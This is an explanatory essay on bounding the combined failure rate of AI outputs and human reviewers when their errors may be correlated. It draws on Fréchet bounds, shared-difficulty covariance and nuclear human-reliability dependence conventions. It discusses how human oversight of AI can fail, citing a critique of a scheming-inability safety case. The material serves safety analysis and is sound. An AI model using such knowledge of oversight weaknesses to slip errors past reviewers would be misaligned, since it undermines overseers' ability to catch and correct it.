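# Conservative estimates of combined human and AI failure when their dependence is unknown

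## How a safety argument combines AI error with human review

Organisations that use AI for consequential work often have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. For example, a lawyer reads a contract that a model drafted, or an engineer approves code that it wrote. An error gets through only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it. Anyone arguing that the arrangement is safe needs to know how likely this joint failure is.

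People usually know how often the AI errs and how often reviewers miss errors. Multiplying those two rates gives the correct rate of combined failure only if the failures are unrelated. Nuclear and chemical engineers have long faced the same problem with pumps, alarms and plant operators, and they adopted conservative conventions where they could not show that failures were unrelated. Whether those conventions suit a person reviewing AI output is a newer and less settled question.

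### Safety arguments and credit

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard when it began sketching safety cases for advanced AI. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. For a firm whose model summarises contracts, the claim might be that at most one summary in 500 reaches a client with a wrong figure. The evidence would be test results for the model and for the reviewers, and the argument would be the calculation that combines them into one probability.

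The credit for a safeguard is the reduction in risk that the argument claims for it. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) gives an example from fuel storage, with illustrative figures. Operators filling a tank from a ship open the valves to the wrong tank about once in 200 fills. At 50 fills a year, that makes 0.25 errors a year, or one potential overfill every four years if nothing else intervenes. A high-level alarm that fails one time in ten would cut this to 0.025 a year, and that tenfold reduction is the alarm's credit. Chambers allows no more credit than this because the gauge behind the alarm does not meet the relevant safety standard. The same gauge also controls the filling, so if it sticks, it can cause an overfill and disable the alarm at once. The alarm gets no credit for that accident, however reliable it is otherwise.

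A safety argument can also rely on human action, and plant owners have sometimes relied on it too much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that more plants were counting on operators to perform actions that automatic systems had previously performed, often without enough thought about human performance. At Salem Unit 2, the plant's owner assumed that crews would have 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply, but its simulator could not reproduce the valve failure that would leave them the least time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly criticizes Google DeepMind's safety case for relying on human oversight without adequately specifying what the overseers would do, although alert fatigue, time pressure and the volume of output could all make that oversight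 fail.

### Separate, conditional and joint probability

Suppose an AI makes an error of the relevant kind in 2% of its outputs, and a reviewer misses 10% of such errors. The AI error rate, a, is then 0.02, and the reviewer miss rate, b, is 0.1. A test team can measure b by planting known errors (seeded errors) in the material and counting how many the reviewer catches. Measured this way, b describes errors that did not come from the AI under review. Both a and b are separate probabilities, meaning that each describes one party alone.

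The conditional miss rate is the probability that the reviewer misses an error, given that this AI made it. The joint failure probability follows from it exactly:

joint failure probability = a × conditional miss rate

That equation holds whatever the dependence between the AI and the reviewer. Replacing the conditional miss rate with b is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that knowing one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The substitution gives the independence product, 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Over 10,000 outputs, the AI makes 200 errors and the reviewer misses 20 of them. If the reviewer in fact misses half of this AI's errors, 100 get through and the joint failure probability is 0.01, five times higher, even though a and b are unchanged.

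Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a laboratory researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%, and multiplies their miss rates of 20% and 30% to get a 6% chance that both miss a hazard. This treats the misses as independent, so the 6% doesn't account for correlated errors, such as when people defer uncritically to wrong AI output. Radpour warns that correlated errors are the most dangerous case.

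If safeguards fail independently, the probability that all of them fail shrinks very fast as more are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is still 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing. The individual failure rates are consistent with both answers, which differ by a factor of a billion. Layer of protection analysis, the method behind the fuel-tank example, requires independence between layers for this reason. Slides from the UK Health and Safety Executive's laboratory (HSE, 2016) describe demonstrating this independence for operators as "problematic", since an operator often both runs the process and guards against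 its failures.

Measuring the combined result directly would avoid the problem and is sometimes feasible. In a case study of AI-assisted tender evaluation in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the AI and human reviewers together produced inconsistent results 2.8% of the time, against a limit of 5%. Rarer failures need far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of joint failure is below 0.002, an auditor who knows the right answers must check about 1,500 outputs and find no joint failures. Showing that it is below one in ten billion would take about 30 billion outputs. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure probabilities life-critical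 software needs.

### Why failures coincide

Two parties who never communicate can still fail together, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee considered the share of programmers who would get each input wrong. If that share is the same for every input, programs by different teams fail independently. If it varies, the probability that two programs fail together exceeds the product of their failure rates by the variance of the share.

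Their illustration uses two coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, and both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, where independence would give 0.25. The gap is small here but can be much larger. For programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, Eckhardt and Lee calculated the improvement from a majority vote among five versions. It was more than five orders of magnitude under independence, but about two with a spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable to expect.

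An AI and its reviewer may find different cases hard, so each needs its own measure of difficulty. Let a(x) be the probability that the AI errs on case x, and b(x) the probability that the reviewer misses an error in case x. If the two failures are unrelated within any single case, then

joint failure probability = E[a(x)] × E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x))

where E is the average over cases in the proportions in which they arise in use, and the covariance measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives this formula with other letters, b(x) for the builder's error and t(x) for the verifier's miss, so that it reads E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t). The product of averages is the independence product a × b, provided that the test team spread its seeded errors over cases in their normal proportions. When a(x) and b(x) both rise with some common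 difficulty, the covariance cannot be negative. It is zero only in special cases, for instance if one of the two probabilities never varies.

The running example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, for the AI and the reviewer alike:

| Cases | Outputs | AI error probability | AI errors | Reviewer miss probability | AI errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
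| Easy | 8,000 | 0.005 | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 0.08 | 160 | 0.30 | 48 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.10 (average over outputs) | 50 |

The averages are still a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, but 50 errors get through instead of the 20 expected under independence. The joint failure probability is 0.005, the sum of the product ab (0.002) and the covariance (0.003). The reviewer misses 50 of the AI's 200 errors, a conditional miss rate of 0.25. Seeding errors evenly across the outputs would not reveal this, because the AI's own errors fall mostly in the hard cases, where the reviewer is weakest. Of 1,000 seeded errors, 800 would land in easy cases, where the reviewer would miss 40, and 200 in hard cases, where the reviewer would miss 60. The measured miss rate would be 100 in 1,000, the same as the average b = 0.1.

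The sign of the covariance depends on the particular AI and reviewer. Suppose instead that the AI is more likely to fail on cases people find easy, where the reviewer's miss probability is 0.02, compared with 0.12 elsewhere. The average b is again 0.1, but the reviewer now lets through only about 8 errors in 10,000 outputs, fewer than independence predicts. Arguing for human review on the grounds that people and machines have different weaknesses amounts to claiming that this second pattern is closer to the truth. That claim may be right in some settings, but neither a nor b is evidence for it.

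People who work separately can still fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. In the best-known measurement of this, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs separately from one specification and ran them all on the same million test cases. More than one program failed on 1,255 of those cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected under Knight and Leveson's model of independent failure.

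Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and found 429 coincident failures where independence predicted about 115. They traced many of these to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A reviewer who works from the same ambiguous instructions as the AI is exposed to the same problem. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Dependence therefore reduces the credit a second safeguard deserves but does not necessarily eliminate it, and the reduction varies with the cases. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), the assumption of independent errors is most plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are sparse and look like noise, and it fails where person and model share a systematic weakness.

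### Parallel work and review

In all of these examples the parties work in parallel, each doing the task without seeing the other's answer. In review, the person starts from the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it, but much of the mathematics of human–AI teams describes parallel work. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, assume that human and AI judgements are independent given the true answer. They describe this as an idealised setting in which neither has access to the other's output, and acknowledge that it may not hold in many real deployments.

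The covariance formula assumes that the two failures are independent within any single case, but human review can break that assumption. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first may adopt its assumptions, and Ghanem points out that the reviewer's misses are then no longer independent of the AI's errors. The AI may also give a plausible explanation for its wrong answer, which a seeded error lacks. The relevant quantity is then the probability that the reviewer misses the AI's own error in case x, which can be higher than b(x) even if every case is equally hard.

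Suppose, for illustration, that the influence of the AI's answer doubles the reviewer's miss probability throughout the table, to 0.1 in easy cases and 0.6 in hard ones. The reviewer then misses 4 easy errors and 96 hard ones, 100 in all. Shared difficulty raised the joint failure probability from 0.002 to 0.005, and the AI's influence doubles it to 0.01. Ghanem's remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's, which makes review more like parallel work. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly AI advice influences reviewers in practice.

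### The conventions and the rival view

An analyst who has a and b but knows nothing about the dependence between them can proceed in several ways:

- Bounds from the separate rates use the highest joint failure probability that a and b allow, which is the upper Fréchet bound.
- Complete dependence by default means assuming that once the AI errs the reviewer misses the error with certainty, unless someone shows otherwise.
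- Fixed limits on human credit restrict the risk reduction that an argument may claim for a person's action, however well that person performs in tests.
- A minimum share of common-cause failure reserves some fraction of failures for causes that defeat both safeguards at once.

The rival view is that analysts should estimate the dependence from data. For instance, they could use Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, which compares how often a reviewer misses the AI's own errors with how often the reviewer misses errors inserted deliberately.

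The conventions can be compared by their pessimism factor, which is the joint failure probability under a convention divided by the independence product. In the running example, a convention that yields 0.01 has a pessimism factor of 0.01 / 0.002 = 5. The factor measures how far a convention's estimate is from independence, but the convention is conservative only if that estimate is at least as high as the real joint failure probability. If the real probability were 0.005, as in the table of easy and hard cases, a convention with a factor of 2 would give 0.004 and understate the risk, while one with a factor of 5 would give 0.01 and overstate it twofold.

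## Bounding joint failure from the separate failure rates alone

An analyst who knows a and b, but not how the two failures are related, can still rule out many values of the joint failure probability. On one view, the analyst should report the range that a and b allow and claim no joint failure probability lower than its upper end. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya argue for this restraint in general in *Whereof one cannot speak*. An analyst who knows only the smallest and largest values a quantity can take conventionally assumes a uniform distribution, which treats every value in between as equally likely. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya object that the analyst claimed only that the probabilities were unknown, not that they were equal. They consider such defaults closer to wishful thinking than to scientific deduction.

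Multiplying a by b without evidence of independence is a default of the same kind. In a 2004 report for Sandia National Laboratories in the US, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues conclude that the default should be to assume nothing about dependence.

### Deriving the bounds

In the running example of 10,000 outputs, a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, so the AI errs in 200 outputs, and there are 1,000 in which the reviewer would miss an error if there were one. Joint failures are the outputs in both groups. There can be at most 200, the size of the smaller group. There may also be none, because the two groups total only 1,200 outputs and need not overlap. They must overlap only when their sizes add up to more than 10,000. If the AI erred in 7,000 outputs and the reviewer would miss errors in 6,000, at least 3,000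 outputs would be in both groups.

The general argument takes two steps. The probability that at least one party fails is a + b − P(both fail), because adding a and b counts the overlap twice. No probability exceeds 1, so P(both fail) must be at least a + b − 1, and it cannot be negative. Joint failure is also a part of each separate failure, so it can be no more probable than either. Together these give the Fréchet bounds:

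max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

Both ends of the range are possible. In a batch of 10,000 numbered outputs, the AI's errors might be outputs 1 to 200. If the reviewer's blind spots are outputs 1 to 1,000, every AI error gets through and the joint failure probability is 0.02. If they are outputs 9,001 to 10,000, the reviewer catches every AI error and the probability is 0. Shifting the blind spots one output at a time between these positions gives every possible value in between. All these arrangements have the same a and b, so the bounds are sharp, meaning that no formula using only a and b can give a narrower range that is always right.

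### From Boole to risk analysis

The mathematician George Boole worked on this problem in 1854. According to Ferson and Sentz, in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees*, he understood what follows from making no assumption about dependence and anticipated the inequalities now named after Maurice Fréchet, although critics often call his treatment cavalier or even wrong. Fréchet proved in 1935 that these inequalities cover every possible dependence and that no narrower bounds do.

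Later work extended the result to more complicated systems. Salako (2025) recounts in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* that Theodore Hailperin showed how to bound the probability of any logical combination of events by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. Ferson and others then turned the bounds into a practical method for risk analysts, with software to do the calculations. *Probability Bounds Analysis Solves the Problem of Incomplete Specification* (2001) presents the software as a way to avoid "assumptions of convenience", including assumptions about dependence, that make an assessment less credible.

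The approach is still in use. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) applies bounds of this type when an analyst cannot defend any model of the dependence. Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026) prescribes the Fréchet bounds for the safeguards around AI systems unless those safeguards have been shown to be independent.

### The pressure tank

The Sandia report illustrates the effect with a standard engineering example, a pump that fills a tank with compressed air. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens, which releases relay K2 and stops the pump. If the pump is still running after 60 seconds, a timer shuts the system down. A fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of component failures, shows three ways the tank can rupture. The tank can fail, K2 can fail, or the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown can both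 fail.

Ferson and colleagues put the probability of rupture at about 35 per million demands if all the components fail independently. With no assumption about dependence, it lies somewhere between 30 and 140 per million. Working through their component rates shows where the increase comes from:

| Route to rupture | Independence (per million demands) | Highest value with no assumption (per million demands) |
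|---|---|---|
| Tank fails | 5 | 5 |
| Relay K2 fails | 30 | 30 |
| Pressure switch and emergency shutdown both fail | 0.016 | 100 |
| Any of these | 35 | 135 |

Almost all of the increase comes from the one route that needs two failures. The pressure switch fails 100 times per million demands and the shutdown up to 160 times. If the failures are independent, both fail about once in 60 million demands, which is negligible beside the other routes. If the shutdown fails every time the switch does, both fail 100 times per million demands, about 6,000 times as often, and this route becomes the main cause of rupture. The total rises only fourfold because the two single-component routes already contribute 35 per million. An AI and its reviewer are like the switch and the shutdown, but with no other routes to failure, so the total rises by the same factor as the joint failure rate.

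### How much the bound adds when both safeguards must fail

For two safeguards, the pessimism factor of the upper bound is

min(a, b) / (a × b) = 1 / max(a, b)

The smaller rate cancels, so the factor depends only on the failure rate of the less reliable of the two. In the running example it is 1/0.1 = 10. The next table keeps the AI error rate at 0.02 and varies the reviewer's.

| Reviewer miss rate | Independence product | Upper Fréchet bound | Pessimism factor |
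|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 50 |

As long as reviewers miss errors at a higher rate than the AI makes them, improving the reviewers lowers the estimate that assumes independence but leaves the bound unchanged, so the bound becomes more pessimistic by comparison. For example, if the AI's error rate is 5% or lower, an organisation that trained its reviewers to miss 5% of errors instead of 20% would see no change in the bound.

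Radpour calculates that the laboratory researcher, who misses 20% of hazards, and a weaker AI assistant that misses 40% would together miss 8%, a gain of 12 percentage points over the researcher alone. But the separate rates are also compatible with a joint miss rate of 20%, in which case the assistant adds nothing.

With three safeguards, the upper bound on joint failure is the smallest of the three failure rates, so a third safeguard lowers the bound only if its own failure rate is below both of the others. For example, adding a second reviewer who also misses 10% of errors leaves the bound at 0.02, while the joint failure rate calculated by assuming independence falls to 0.0002. The pessimism factor, which is the ratio of the bound to that rate, rises from 10 to 100.

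Voting can be even worse. Salako derives sharp bounds for the probability that at least k out of n events occur. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and that an error gets through if at least two of them miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability that an error gets through is 2.8%, but Salako's formula gives an upper bound of 15%, higher than any one reviewer's miss rate. The worst case occurs when each of the three pairs shares a different blind spot covering 5% of errors. Each reviewer belongs to two pairs and so misses 10%, but the panel misses all 15%.

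### When any single failure is fatal

The bounds are much tighter for a system that fails if any one of its parts fails. The probability that at least one of two failures occurs lies between max(a, b) and min(a + b, 1). Ferson and colleagues give an example with failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. The probability that both failures occur lies between 0 and 0.001, and the upper bound is 500 times the value under independence. The probability that at least one occurs lies between 0.002 and 0.003, and independence gives 0.002998, very close to the upper bound. Rare independent failures seldom occur together, so the probability of at least one is almost equal to a + b.

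Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this bound to AI agents. Their example is a care-home robot, directed by a language model, that visits residents and brings them water. One layer of checks compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's rules, another decides whether conditions in the building allow it to act, and a third limits its movements and the force of its arm. The robot is safe only if all three succeed. With illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the failure rates add up to 0.23, so the probability that all three succeed is at least 0.77, however the failures depend on one another. If the layers failed independently, it would be 0.787. Dropping the independence assumption therefore raises the estimated probability of failure from 0.213 to 0.23, or by about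 8%.

If harm instead required all three layers to fail, its probability would be 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004 under independence, and the upper bound would be 0.05, a pessimism factor of 125.

Positive dependence also has opposite effects in the two kinds of system. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes this as a duality. If errors cluster in the same runs of an agent, fewer runs contain any error, which is good when a single error is fatal, but the same clustering is bad for redundant safeguards. When dependence is positive, multiplying success rates is therefore conservative for a chain of steps that must all succeed, but multiplying the human and AI failure rates understates the risk in human review.

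Even for chains, the bounds are tight only if failures are rare. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example with four AI components that each succeed 75% of the time. If their failures were independent, all four would succeed with probability 0.32. Without that assumption, the guaranteed minimum is zero, because the four failure rates add up to 1.

### Narrowing the range with partial knowledge

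Analysts who cannot quantify the dependence may still be confident of its direction, for example because two components share a manufacturer and a repair history. If the dependence can only be positive, the joint failure probability lies between ab and min(a, b), as Ferson and colleagues set out. In the running example, the range shrinks from 0–0.02 to 0.002–0.02. This does not help a safety argument, which depends on the upper bound. Evidence that the dependence can only be negative is far more valuable, because the upper bound then falls to ab. Such evidence would have to show that the reviewer is at least as good on the AI's errors as on errors in general.

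A limit on the correlation between the two failures lowers the upper end directly. If r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each failure coded as 1 and each success as 0, then

P(both fail) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

For a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, the square root is 0.042. If an analyst could show that r is at most 0.1, the joint failure probability would be at most 0.002 + 0.0042 = 0.0062, less than a third of the Fréchet bound.

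Correlations between rare events are easy to misread, however. Ferson and colleagues point out that the coefficient usually cannot reach 1 when the two rates differ. Here its maximum is 0.43, reached when the reviewer misses every AI error. In the earlier table of easy and hard cases, the correlation was only 0.07, which would look negligible in many fields, yet 50 errors got through instead of 20.

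With three or more safeguards, measuring how often some of them fail together can lower the upper bound on how often they all do. Suppose tests show the AI and the first reviewer failing together on 0.5% of outputs. All three safeguards cannot fail together more often than those two do, so the upper bound after adding a second reviewer is 0.5% instead of 2%. This holds however the second reviewer's misses relate to the others.

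Combining several measured overlaps takes more care, as the robot example shows. Bensalem and colleagues suppose that each pair of layers fails together with probability 0.02. They add all three overlaps to the basic bound of 0.77 and present the result, 0.83, as a lower bound on safety. But their own exact calculation, which includes the probability that all three layers fail together, gives 0.826, so 0.83 cannot be a lower bound. Cases in which all three layers fail belong to every pair, so adding all three overlaps adds those cases back once too often. Adding only two overlaps is safe and gives 0.81. The highest safety these overlaps allow is 0.83, which is reached only if the three layers never all fail at once. Knowing the three pairwise overlaps therefore narrows the possible range for safety from 0.77 to 0.90 down to 0.81 to 0.83.

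Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained a similar gain from real data on a four-stage chain of AI agents. They used linear programming to calculate the lowest probability of overall success consistent with their measurements, allowing for sampling error. This lower bound was 0.2455 when they used the success rates for each stage and each pair of stages. Adding the rates at which each set of three stages succeeded together raised it to 0.4116 and narrowed the range of possible values by 86%.

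### The objection that review earns no credit

If the AI errs less often than the reviewer misses errors, min(a, b) is a, and the bound on joint failure is the same as if nobody had reviewed the output. This is probably common, since organisations tend to deploy AI where it errs rarely, and people who check for rare errors miss many of them. Review lowers the bound only when b is smaller than a. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, for example, the bound is 0.1, half the AI error rate, and even that depends on b being the right rate for this AI's errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who favour measuring overlaps, describe the guarantee available without any assumption as "right and useless".

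Defenders reply that a loose bound accurately reflects how little the analyst knows. Ferson and colleagues quote Robert Williamson, who developed many of the methods for calculating with such bounds. He conceded that the bounds can quickly become loose, but took this to show "the danger, even in simple problems, of assuming independence" for the sake of a single number. If the range is already as narrow as the inputs permit, narrowing it further requires more evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept this part of the argument. Because the bounds are sharp, some possible pattern of failures always produces the worst case. They write that "Tightening requires more moments, not more optimism", where moments are measured rates of joint success.

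Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya also argued that their bounds are not extreme in the way that many worst-case analyses are, because the bounds exclude impossible outcomes and cover the same overall range as a conventional simulation. That defence is less convincing here, because they were discussing sums of uncertain quantities, such as doses from several sources. For two rare failures that must coincide, the upper bound can be ten or fifty times the independence product, and using it can amount to ignoring one safeguard altogether.

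The reply is still correct about what a and b imply, but few analysts know only a and b. In the running example, the joint failure probability reaches 0.02 only if the reviewer catches 90% of seeded errors and none of the AI's own. An organisation whose records show reviewers regularly catching the AI's real mistakes has evidence against that extreme. Ferson and colleagues advise using the no-assumption bounds only where an analyst cannot justify tighter ones, which does not justify ignoring such records.

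## Assuming complete dependence unless independence is shown

An analyst who reports the upper Fréchet bound makes no assumption about dependence. Nuclear risk analysts often start by assuming complete dependence instead. Anyone who claims that a second person makes failure less likely must then give a good reason to relax that assumption.

If dependence is complete, the reviewer in the running example misses all 200 of the AI's errors, and the joint failure probability is 0.02, the same as the upper Fréchet bound. Tightening the bound requires more information about the probabilities, but an argument about how the reviewer works can be enough to justify assuming less dependence.

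### The default in nuclear risk analysis

Human reliability analysts estimate how often people fail at defined tasks, such as starting a backup pump. Their estimates go into a model of the whole plant, which lists the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident. A single combination can include several human failures. Conventional methods treat all the human failures in a combination as fully dependent unless an analyst justifies assuming less dependence, according to Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*.

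One practical reason for caution is that analysts can discard a combination of failures before checking whether the failures are related. A plant model contains so many combinations that analysts drop those with probabilities below a cut-off, and multiplying several small human error probabilities together can push a combination below it. Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues (2014), in *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, therefore insist that analysts deal with dependence before they discard anything.

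Wrongly assuming independence can also cause a very large error. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes two neighbouring valves that an operator must reopen after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, and the operator forgets a valve of this type one time in 100. If the two errors were independent, the probability of failure would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But an operator who forgets one of these valves is sure to forget the other, so the actual probability is 0.01, a hundred times higher.

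The handbook sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann developed at Sandia for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The 1980 edition was a draft, and the final version followed in 1983. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) describes dependence between the small steps of a task as the rule in THERP, with analysts having to justify independence. However, Swain and Guttmann called complete dependence between two people unusual, though less unusual than zero dependence, and expected most cases to fall in between.

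### The five THERP levels

To cover the cases in between, Swain and Guttmann divided the range into five levels. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second person fails, given that the first has. The table applies the formulas to the running example, with b = 0.1 and 200 AI errors in 10,000 outputs.

| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate | Degree of dependence (d) | Value at b = 0.1 | AI errors missed | Pessimism factor |
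|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | b | 0 | 0.10 | 20 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19b)/20 | 1/20 | 0.145 | 29 | 1.45 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6b)/7 | 1/7 | 0.229 | 46 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + b)/2 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 110 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 10 |

All five formulas have the same form, d + (1 − d)b. For low dependence, for example, (1 + 19b)/20 equals 1/20 + (19/20)b, so d is 1/20. Yang and Park (2026) write the levels as a single equation of this form, with d as a percentage, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

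In one reading of the formula, a share d of the AI's errors always gets past the reviewer, who misses the rest at the usual rate b. At moderate dependence, d is one-seventh, so about 29 of the 200 errors get through automatically. The reviewer also misses 10% of the other 171, or about 17, for a total of 46.

The conditional miss rate can never fall below d. However good the reviewers are, they can reduce the number of errors by a factor of at most 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate dependence and 2 at high dependence. The pessimism factor, 1 − d + d/b, therefore grows as reviewers improve. At low dependence it is 1.45 for a reviewer who misses 10% of errors, about 6 for one who misses 1%, and about 51 for one who misses 0.1%. Swain and Guttmann considered this an advantage because they distrusted very low estimates of human error.

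The earlier table of easy and hard cases illustrates the levels. Shared difficulty alone led the reviewer to miss 50 of the AI's 200 errors, which corresponds to d = 1/6. An analyst who assumed moderate dependence would have predicted 46 missed errors, slightly understating the risk. When the AI's answer also influenced the reviewer, the reviewer missed 100 errors (d = 0.44). The analyst would have predicted 110 by assuming high dependence, but still only 46 by assuming moderate dependence, less than half the actual number.

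### How analysts choose a level

Swain and Guttmann offer guidelines for choosing a level of dependence. Dependence increases when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they serve related functions, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. An analyst who hesitates between two levels should choose the higher one. Where data on the actual dependence exist, the analyst should use them instead of the model.

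Swain and Guttmann's example of a tax return shows how dependence varies with the method of checking. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same way, the two attempts have high dependence. Adding from the bottom up the second time lowers the dependence, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If the person waits 24 hours and starts afresh, the arithmetic is essentially independent, but Swain and Guttmann suggest high or complete dependence for the reading of an ambiguous instruction even then. A tax firm that works only from the customer's own records depends on them completely and cannot catch a plausible error in them. A reviewer who sees only an AI's summary of a contract is in the same position.

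SPAR-H, a simplified method published by the NRC, uses a shorter list of factors: whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues appear between them. Whaley and Kelly offer a psychological explanation for these factors, which is that people who have misunderstood a situation tend to keep acting on the misunderstanding until new information corrects it. An alarm, a colleague from outside the crew, or even a short break can end the dependence, but only if it changes how they see the situation.

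Whaley and Kelly analyse an incident at a shut-down reactor where a relief valve stuck open and coolant drained away. In the accident sequence that contributed most to the risk, operators fail to recognise the loss of coolant and then fail to inject more water in the 70 minutes before the core is damaged. Whaley and Kelly set the dependence between these two failures at zero, although the same crew handles both tasks, which might suggest strong dependence. They reasoned that the falling water level would disturb the pumps and trigger alarms, forcing the operators to think again.

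Dependence also varies with the kind of error. An operator who misdiagnoses a problem is more likely to fail at the next task, but one who understands the situation and presses the wrong button is not. By analogy, an AI's plausible misreading of a contract clause could mislead a reviewer, while a misplaced decimal point might not affect the reviewer's judgement.

Stress needs separate treatment because it makes errors more likely in both tasks. Whaley and Kelly advise that analysts who have already raised each task's error probability to allow for stress or time pressure should not count them again as dependence. In AI review, a b measured under realistic working conditions already includes the general effects of fatigue and haste on reviewers, so only an effect specific to the AI's own errors should raise d.

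Sometimes no single level of dependence fits. Swain and Guttmann consider a technician who sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. If the resulting errors are small, they judge that the technician will accept the first adjustment but has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious when the second instrument also needs adjusting. Given the faulty set-up, the probability that all three instruments are miscalibrated is then 0.1. If the errors are large, the technician has a 90% chance of noticing at the first instrument and a 99% chance at the second, so the probability falls to 0.001. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but they show how dependence can vary a hundredfold with the visibility of an error. A reviewer might likewise catch nearly all of an AI's absurd mistakes but few of its plausible ones.

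SPAR-H also sets minimum levels of dependence when several people check the same work in turn. Dependence must be at least moderate if a checker makes the third error and at least high if a checker makes the fourth, unless the analyst has a compelling reason to choose a lower level. In AI review, the AI's mistake would be the first error and the first reviewer's miss the second. A second reviewer who misses 10% of seeded errors would miss at least 23% of the errors that reach them, and a similar third reviewer at least 55%. Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder, and to relationships that make a lapse by both people more likely, such as when the checker knows and trusts the operator and may not have to fill in a form.

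### How IDHEAS-DEP sorts pairs of failures

In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) describe the NRC's newer method. Analysts take human failures in pairs, in chronological order, and sort each pair into one of three groups, without first presuming complete dependence.

A pair is completely dependent only if it meets three conditions. Both actions follow the same procedure, the first failure is likely to result from a fault in that procedure, such as ambiguous wording, and there is no opportunity to recover from the fault before the second action. For any other pair, the analyst asks whether the two actions:

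- involve the same or connected functions or systems
- happen close together in time, or have cues that do
- involve the same people
- take place in the same location, or under the same adverse conditions
- follow the same procedure

If the answer is no every time, the pair is independent. A single yes puts it in between, and the analyst must investigate further.

Kichline and colleagues wrote the method for pairs of human actions, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. An AI and its human reviewer could still be completely dependent, for example if the AI approves an expense claim because it misread an ambiguous company policy, and the reviewer checks the claim against the same wording with nobody else to consult. Most review would fall between independence and complete dependence, because the AI and the reviewer serve the same function and often follow the same instructions.

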